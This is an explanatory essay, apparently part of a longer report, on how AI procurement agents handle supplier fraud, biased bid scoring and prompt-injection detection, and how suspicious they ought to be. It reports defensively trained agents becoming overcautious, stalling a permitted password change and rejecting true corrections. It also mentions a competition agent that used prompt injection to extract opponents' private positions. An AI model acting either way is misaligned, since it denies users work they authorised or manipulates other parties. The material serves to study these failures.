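In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models choose suppliers. Each of 18 models completed five runs, in which it ran online shops for a simulated year and bought stock from a list of 576 suppliers. Of these, 152 were frauds, and their opening prices looked the same as everyone else's. Some gave themselves away in their messages, for example by demanding a membership fee. Others seemed ordinary until they delivered too little or sent defective goods.

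Claude Opus 4.7 sent 0.1% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers, the lowest share, and Qwen3.5-Plus sent 20%, the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1.43 million, even though 18% of its spending went to frauds. The simulated frauds usually delivered something the agent could sell, so being cheated cost less than it might in real life. The share going to frauds also varied a lot between runs of the same model, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

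The models were good at resisting an obvious trick, paying a membership fee only three times in 90 simulated years. Defective goods accounted for 53% of the money that went to fraudulent suppliers, and short deliveries accounted for the next largest share. Of the 1,141 deals with these suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. Much of the loss therefore came from returning to a supplier that had already cheated.

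In one case, GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones from a supplier of defective goods. Eighteen days later it had sold four and had no returns, so it praised the "clean return history" and ordered 20 more at a higher price. But returns took three to seven days to arrive, and the four phones were still within that period. Ten days later, customers were returning half of the phones sold from the first batch. The agent had been right that there were no returns, but this was almost no evidence of quality, because even a bad batch would have had none yet.

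In another case, the same model ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen and received 103. The delivery notice gave the number that had arrived but not the number ordered, and the agent never compared them. It could have caught the shortfall by keeping a record of what it had bought, without understanding the supplier's motives.

Experience didn't seem to help the models. For 17 of the 18, fraudulent suppliers took a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. Most models also failed to keep the good prices they had won from honest suppliers. Fan and colleagues suggest poor memory may be one reason for the pricing problem, since the software deleted old messages and the models made little use of the notes they could keep. A procurement agent could avoid some of these problems by storing prices, deliveries and returns in an ordinary database and reading a supplier's entry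 before each order.

### Models that score bids

No published experiment appears to test how language models score real supplier bids, so the evidence comes from similar tasks. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models' scores changed with the order of the scoring rubric and the labels used for the scores, though neither is related to the quality of the work.

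*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) lists other biases that earlier studies found, including a preference for longer answers and a reluctance to give very high or low scores. That reluctance could matter a lot when a company combines quality with price. Suppose one bidder deserves 90 for quality and gets 60 for its price, while a cheaper one deserves 60 for quality and gets 100 for its price. With weights of 60% for quality and 40% for price, the better bidder wins by 78 to 76. If a model gives them 80 and 65 for quality instead, the cheaper one wins by 79 to 72. A model that avoids extreme scores can therefore favour low bids, including those from suppliers that plan to charge for changes later.

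Models may also favour text written by a model. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. Compared with human raters, the model that rated both scored the machine-written feedback higher and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. If this carries over to procurement, a supplier could gain points by writing its bid with the same model the buyer uses.

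Model scorers can be lenient too. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored assessments of merchant risk an average of 0.46 points higher than 26 payment-industry experts did. If a model raises every bid's score equally, the ranking stays the same, but more suppliers will pass a minimum standard.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on academic documents in which averaging several scores, with slight changes to the prompt each time, gave better results. This method should reduce random variation and the effects of any one prompt, but it won't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long bids. A company could test for such a bias by giving the model two versions of a bid with the same facts but different wording.

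A company can also choose bidding rules that encourage suppliers to bid their true costs. In one kind of auction, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. A supplier's bid then affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so it gains nothing by misstating its costs. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in an auction based on the same principle. One bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so only once, although its bids were usually close. So even under such rules, a buyer can't assume that a supplier's agent reports its exact costs.

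### Procurement agents in use

Companies were using software to negotiate with suppliers before ChatGPT existed. Fortune (2021) described how the start-up Pactum used a chatbot to automate contract negotiations for Walmart and other large companies. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, the chatbot took days to finish negotiations that could previously take several weeks. Walmart used it for smaller equipment contracts, such as those for shopping carts, but not for the goods it sells.

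Walmart told Bloomberg in 2023 that it had reached deals with 68% of suppliers this way, and Bloomberg reported average savings of 3%, according to Gizmodo. Three in four suppliers had told Walmart they preferred negotiating with the AI. These figures are more useful than a vendor's because they come from a buyer, but they don't show what human negotiators would have saved. Suppliers that want more orders from Walmart also have a reason to say they like its chatbot. A case study from the Thunderbird School of Global Management reports efficiency gains in pilots at Walmart and Maersk, but also difficulties maintaining supplier relationships.

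By 2025, companies were giving AI negotiation systems different amounts of freedom. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart let AI agree restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, a person approved the final deal, and the system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. Starting with cheap items that a company buys often makes sense because each mistake is small and the supplier wants the next order.

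AI can also help after a deal is signed. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a carmaker that used language models to read thousands of contracts and found price cuts that its suppliers had agreed to but its purchasing staff had never claimed. This saved millions of dollars.

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale and sign binding contracts, though rules about the agents' authority lag behind this practice. It also describes an MIT-led competition in which one successful agent used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their private positions. A supplier could try the same attack on a company's purchasing agent. Pactum says that more than 50 large companies use its software for $55 billion of spending, but these vendor figures don't measure how well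 the software judges suppliers.

None of these reports covers how often suppliers went on to deliver late, send poor goods or charge extra for changes. A 3% saving on the contract price could disappear if suppliers recover it in these ways. Companies that use the software could check whether this happens by comparing the final cost and delivery record of contracts it negotiated with those of similar contracts their staff negotiated.

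## How much suspicion is right

A company buying 500 laptops can test ten at random before it pays, but it can't test everything the supplier tells it, and if it believed no suppliers, it couldn't buy any laptops. An agent likewise needs a policy for the claims it can't or doesn't check. It could judge each claim by its content alone, distrust everyone who isn't a principal, or infer what each author wants and discount their claims accordingly.

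### Three policies

An agent that judges content alone doesn't have to guess the author's intentions. A dealer gains nothing by sounding friendly, and two dealers who send the same test report get the same treatment. This works well for claims the agent can check, but badly for a promise of spare parts in three years, which is equally plausible from an honest dealer and a dishonest one. It also misses selective evidence, because three genuine certificates look fine individually even if the dealer picked them from 20. The agent could treat such claims as unproven, but it would still have to decide how likely they are, and the author's interests may be the best remaining evidence.

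Blanket distrust is the safest policy against manipulation. An agent that gives no weight to outsiders' claims can't be misled by them, and sellers gain nothing by studying how it reads. But the agent also loses good advice, so whether the policy helps overall depends on how common bad advice is. Based on the figures from Robinson and colleagues' experiments, ignoring every adviser beats trusting every adviser only if more than about a third are malicious. If 2% are, the trusting agent succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for one that ignores advice. The break-even point would differ in a real shop, where advisers know less. Comparing average success rates also gives every failure equal weight, which is wrong when one failure could empty a bank account.

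An agent that infers motives uses information that the other two policies ignore. In the earlier example, the same recommendation deserved much more weight from a benevolent dealer without a commission than from a selfish one with a commission. But an agent rarely knows the commission, and language models' estimates of what other parties want are rough. Sellers can also learn to imitate the signs of goodwill that an agent rewards. The agent can therefore be confidently wrong about a motive, which can be worse than not guessing.

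An agent can test what is easy to test, consider the author's motives where it can't test, and distrust outright only the few requests where a mistake would be disastrous. Where it should draw these lines depends on how common manipulation is, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how much effort a check takes.

### Most alarms are false when manipulation is rare

Suppose 2% of the messages an agent reads are manipulative, and its detector flags 90% of those and 5% of honest messages. Out of 1,000 messages, 20 are manipulative, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones. So only 18 of the 67 flagged messages, or 27%, are manipulative.

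The flag is still useful, since it raises the chance of manipulation from 2% to 27%, and a message without a flag has only a 0.2% chance. But an agent that treated every flagged author as a manipulator would be wrong nearly three times out of four. The result depends heavily on the two rates that a developer is least likely to know:

| Share of messages that are manipulative | Share of honest messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are manipulative |
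|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | 3% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |
| 20% | 5% | 82% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic for detectors of prompt injection. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports a test of several defences on 1,000 real workplace emails from the energy company Enron. Each defence flagged between 0% and 5.7% of the emails, and 10% were flagged by at least one. Hidden instructions are easier to define than manipulative motives, so a detector of manipulation would probably do worse.

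*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case. Suppose one interaction in 100 is an attack, and a defence stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of honest interactions through. Of the interactions it stops, 47.6% are attacks. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence has to let 99.9% of honest interactions through to keep that share about the same.

False alarms also add up over a task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out that an agent screening every tool output sees far more honest outputs than malicious ones, so the important measure is a detector's performance at a very low false-alarm rate. If an agent reads 30 honest pages before it buys something, and each has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. If the chance per page is 1%, the total falls to 26%.

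How accurate a detector needs to be depends on what the agent does with a flag. Suppose each flag triggers a check that costs $10. The 67 checks cost $670, or about $37 for each manipulative message caught. Suppose instead that the agent refuses to deal with anyone it flags, and each honest message represents a deal worth $100 to the user. Refusing the 49 honest messages costs her $4,900, or about $272 for each manipulative message caught. A detector that is too crude to justify turning people away may therefore be good enough for choosing whom to check.

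### When to buy, check, ask or walk away

Suppose a dealer offers a laptop for $420. It is worth $520 to the user if his claim about it is true and nothing if the claim is false. The agent puts the probability that it is true at *p*, and a reliable check costs $10. The expected gains are:

Buy unchecked: p · $520 − $420

Check, then buy only if the claim is true: p · $100 − $10

Walk away: $0

Buying without checking breaks even when *p* is 420/520, or about 0.81. If the agent couldn't check, it should buy only when *p* is higher than that.

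If the agent can check, the 0.81 threshold no longer matters. The agent should walk away when *p* is below 0.10, check when *p* is between 0.10 and about 0.976, and buy unchecked only above that. The upper threshold is where the expected loss that checking prevents, (1 − p) · $420, falls to $10.

More generally, let *G* be the gain from buying if the claim is true, *L* the loss if it is false, and *C* the cost of a reliable check. The agent should walk away if the probability that the claim is true is below C/G, buy unchecked if it is above 1 − C/L, and check first if it is in between. In this example, the two thresholds meet when a check costs about $81, and a more expensive check is never worth it.

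| Situation | Walk away below | Buy unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| One laptop, $10 check, no refund | 10% | 97.6% |
| 20 laptops, one $10 check settles the claim for all of them | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| One laptop, $10 check, and a return would cost the user only $30 | 10% | 66.7% |
| One laptop, $50 check, no refund | 50% | 88.1% |
| One laptop, and a $10 check that passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones | 52.5% | 95.6% |

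Higher stakes widen the range in which the agent should check, because the same $10 check protects more money. A right to return the laptop narrows the range, because the agent can then test the laptop by buying it. But the refund policy is also one of the dealer's claims, and if he refuses one return in four, the upper limit of the range rises back to about 92%.

These lines also show when the agent needs to think about motives. If the probabilities for the four dealers in the earlier example (51%, 60%, 75% and 83%) applied to this claim, the agent should pay for the $10 check whichever dealer it faced. If it couldn't check, it should buy only from the benevolent dealer who earns no commission, so its decision would depend on its estimate of the dealer's motives.

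Asking the user is a fourth option. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a similar rule for LookOut, a 1990s Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in between, and opened the calendar when it was high. A needless question usually bothers a user less than an unwanted action does, but asking is slower than doing what the user wanted. The thresholds also varied with the situation. If the user was concentrating on something else, an unwanted action did more harm, so LookOut required a higher probability before acting.

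In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model decide whether to ask the user a question. The model generates possible answers, estimates how much an answer would improve its decision on average, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden on the user. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across tasks that included flight booking and online shopping.

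Dong and colleagues tested questions about things the user knows, such as which flight she would prefer. She usually can't say whether the dealer tested his batteries. So an agent should ask her about her preferences, limits and approval, and check most factual claims elsewhere. If she might know the answer, perhaps because a colleague bought from the same batch, the agent can compare the cost of asking her with the cost of checking. If asking takes $5 worth of her time and her answer would save a $10 check, the agent should ask first only if she is more than 50% likely to know.

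An agent also needs to know when to stop checking. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes a hypothetical market in which shopping agents buy verified facts about products. An agent in this market should stop buying when the next fact is worth less than its price, or less than the trouble of asking a human, and it shouldn't pay for facts it already knows reliably.

### Planning for the worst author

The calculations so far average over honest and dishonest authors. A more cautious agent might assume the worst about each author and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. For the $420 laptop, the most the agent can lose is $420 if it buys, $10 if it checks and nothing if it walks away. An agent that followed this rule would walk away from every dealer without checking.

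A less drastic version considers regret, which is how much worse the agent does than if it had known the truth. Buying could lead to a regret of $420, and walking away to a regret of $100 if the claim was true. Checking never leads to a regret of more than $10, so even an agent with no idea how honest dealers are has a good reason to check.

Averages can mislead when authors can respond to the agent's rule. Suppose an email announces new bank details for an $8,400 payment, and one such email in 1,000 is fraudulent. The expected loss from paying without checking is $8.40, so a phone call that costs $10 seems slightly too expensive. But if fraudsters discover that the agent doesn't call, they will send more of these emails. The call pays for itself once about one email in 840 is fraudulent, and the same agent may be paying bills for thousands of companies, so it should call every time. Calling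 at random half the time might deter a supplier with a reputation to lose, but an anonymous fraudster loses nothing when a call exposes him.

An agent should plan for the worst author when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and when authors can choose their timing or try again. Most of what a shopping agent reads doesn't meet these conditions. A false claim about a laptop's colour does little harm, and treating it like bank fraud would waste the user's time.

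*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) makes the best case for thinking about averages. Its simulated readers get 5% of their news from unreliable sources, and accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Their score is the share of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is misinformation and accepted. Accepting no misinformation would raise the score by 1.5 points, and so would accepting about 62% of reliable news instead of 60%. By the same reasoning, an agent that reads mostly honest messages can easily lose more by doubting them than it gains by catching the dishonest ones.

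The simulation counts every item equally, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out items that could do extraordinary damage. They reply that a reliable item could counter each false one, which would make accepting true items just as valuable. That may hold for news, but if an agent sends an $8,400 payment because of a false email, reading a correct one the next day won't get the money back.

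Tests of detectors are also a better guide to average authors than to the worst ones. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared seven prompt-injection detectors using attackers who never learn from the detector's responses. A detector that catches 90% of such attacks may catch far fewer from someone who keeps rewriting a message until it gets through.

### Agents that reject true corrections

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured both kinds of mistake in the same models. Each model first answered exam-style questions. A simulated user then told it to change its answer, in the same words whether the user was right or wrong. With plain disagreement, the models gave way this often:

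| Model | When the user was right | When the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 40% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna, told to revise only on evidence | 24% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to revise only on evidence | 50% | 28% |

Someone who looked only at the last column would call the GPT-6 models excellent, but they rejected more than half of the true corrections. Basta and colleagues separate two things with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions. If *H* is the share of true corrections a model accepts and *F* the share of false ones, then:

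Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well the model tells true corrections from false ones, and a higher *c* means it is less likely to accept any correction, true or false. The instruction to revise only on evidence raised GPT-6 Luna's *c* from 0.92 to 1.34, while its sensitivity fell slightly, from 1.64 to 1.27. Developers who add such a warning to a prompt should therefore measure both sensitivity and *c*.

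The pressure in this experiment came from a user, who is a principal, so an agent may treat a dealer's corrections differently. The user also gave no reasons, and it isn't unreasonable for an agent to ignore a bare "that's wrong". When the user did cite a textbook (a real one when right, an invented one when wrong), GPT-6 Luna Pro accepted 70% of the true corrections and 14% of the false ones.

In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never changed the address without that confirmation, and changed it at least 98% of the time with it. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure. Even a very agreeable model behaved well when it had a reliable check and a clear rule for using it.

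Training an agent to resist prompt injection can also make it too suspicious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user had told it to change a password without involving her further. The original model found the code it needed through its tools and finished the job, but after defensive training the model stopped and asked her for the code. The paper suggests that such training steers models away from instructions in tool outputs but gives them little practice in acting on legitimate ones.

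Training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't have to make it much worse at ordinary tasks. Researchers trained a Gemma model on tasks that required it to follow legitimate guidance, and taught it to respond to text containing a planted instruction as it would if the instruction weren't there. The attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 1%, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by only one percentage point. An earlier defence, SecAlign++, resisted attacks equally well but lowered performance by seven points.

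Other agents are not suspicious enough of people who find fault with them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents damaged correct work when someone falsely blamed it for a later problem. They damaged work they had just finished more often than work supported by saved evidence. An agent that keeps the battery report it relied on may therefore be less likely to reverse a sound purchase after a false complaint.

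### Agents that skip the check

An agent can also go wrong by not looking. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Eight models chose between packages of coffee and had to request each piece of information separately. In some sessions the researchers imposed a simulated charge of $10 per request. The models chose the lowest price per unit of weight this often:

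| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specifically the lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often didn't ask for the package weight, which is needed to compare unit prices. This isn't clearly a mistake, because a better deal on coffee would rarely save $10. By the rule above, an agent that cared about its user's money should often have skipped the inspection. The specific goal made the models pay for information that may have cost more than it saved.

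The experiment shows that agents respond strongly to how much effort checking takes, and that a precise request makes them less likely to skip the checks that matter. Inspection takes time and computing for most shopping agents, so a developer who wants quick, cheap answers may unintentionally make them check less. A user who wants 20 laptops could ask for "the lowest price with a battery test result for each machine", which makes it harder for the agent to leave the test out.

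Agents don't always check advice, even when checking would take almost no effort. *XYEval* (2026) reports that agents go along with plausible bad advice from users in tasks where they could have verified it.

### Fairness to honest authors

When an agent wrongly distrusts a dealer, the user may miss out on a good laptop and the dealer loses a sale, probably without learning why. In the earlier example, the agent could wrongly distrust 49 honest authors for every 18 manipulators it catches. The problem is worse because these errors mostly don't fall on people at random.

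Shire and Kim found that a detector with nearly perfect scores on a standard test wrongly flagged about a third of honest texts on security-related topics, mainly because the texts were structured like attacks. One simple detector also flagged 25% of honest legal texts. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that an email detector flagged 65.2% of honest texts containing words that are common in attacks. Researchers chose these texts to be difficult, so the figures are weak evidence of how often detectors flag ordinary mail. But a dealer who writes "you must enter the order code before paying" is more likely to set off such a detector than one who writes vaguely.

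In Shire and Kim's tests, extra training on difficult honest texts nearly eliminated a detector's false alarms on similar texts, but many remained on texts from other sources. A detector that passes a test resembling its training data may therefore still be unfair to some kinds of authors. Shire and Kim used only English texts, so their results don't show whether honest authors who write in other languages are wrongly flagged more often.

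An agent that infers motives could make similar mistakes by reading too much into style. A dealer writing in his second language may sound blunt or oddly formal, and a literal translation of a polite phrase can seem pushy. Spelling mistakes used to be a common sign of a scam, but scammers can now get flawless prose from a language model, so spelling mistakes are now mostly a sign that the writer didn't use one.

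Nationality is an even poorer guide. Suppose 1% of dealers in one country make false claims and 2% do in another, so 99% and 98% are honest. The agent should buy the $420 laptop from either country without checking, because both rates are above the 97.6% line. It should check dealers from both for the order of 20, because both rates are below 99.9%. The country would change the decision only if the line fell between 98% and 99%. Even then, nearly all the dealers treated worse would be honest, and the agent would learn much more from a dealer's own test results and delivery record.

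An agent avoids most of this unfairness if it requires the same check from every dealer asking more than a certain price. An honest dealer can send a serial number or a test report in a few minutes, but he can't do anything about a filter that deletes his email.

Developers may also find it hard to notice when an agent is too suspicious. Users complain when the agent trusts a dishonest dealer, but when it rejects an honest one, nobody finds out that the dealer was honest. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore keep making the agent more suspicious. To find wrongful rejections, the developer could have someone review a random sample of the messages the agent rejected, or let the agent place small trial orders with some of the dealers it would otherwise turn down.
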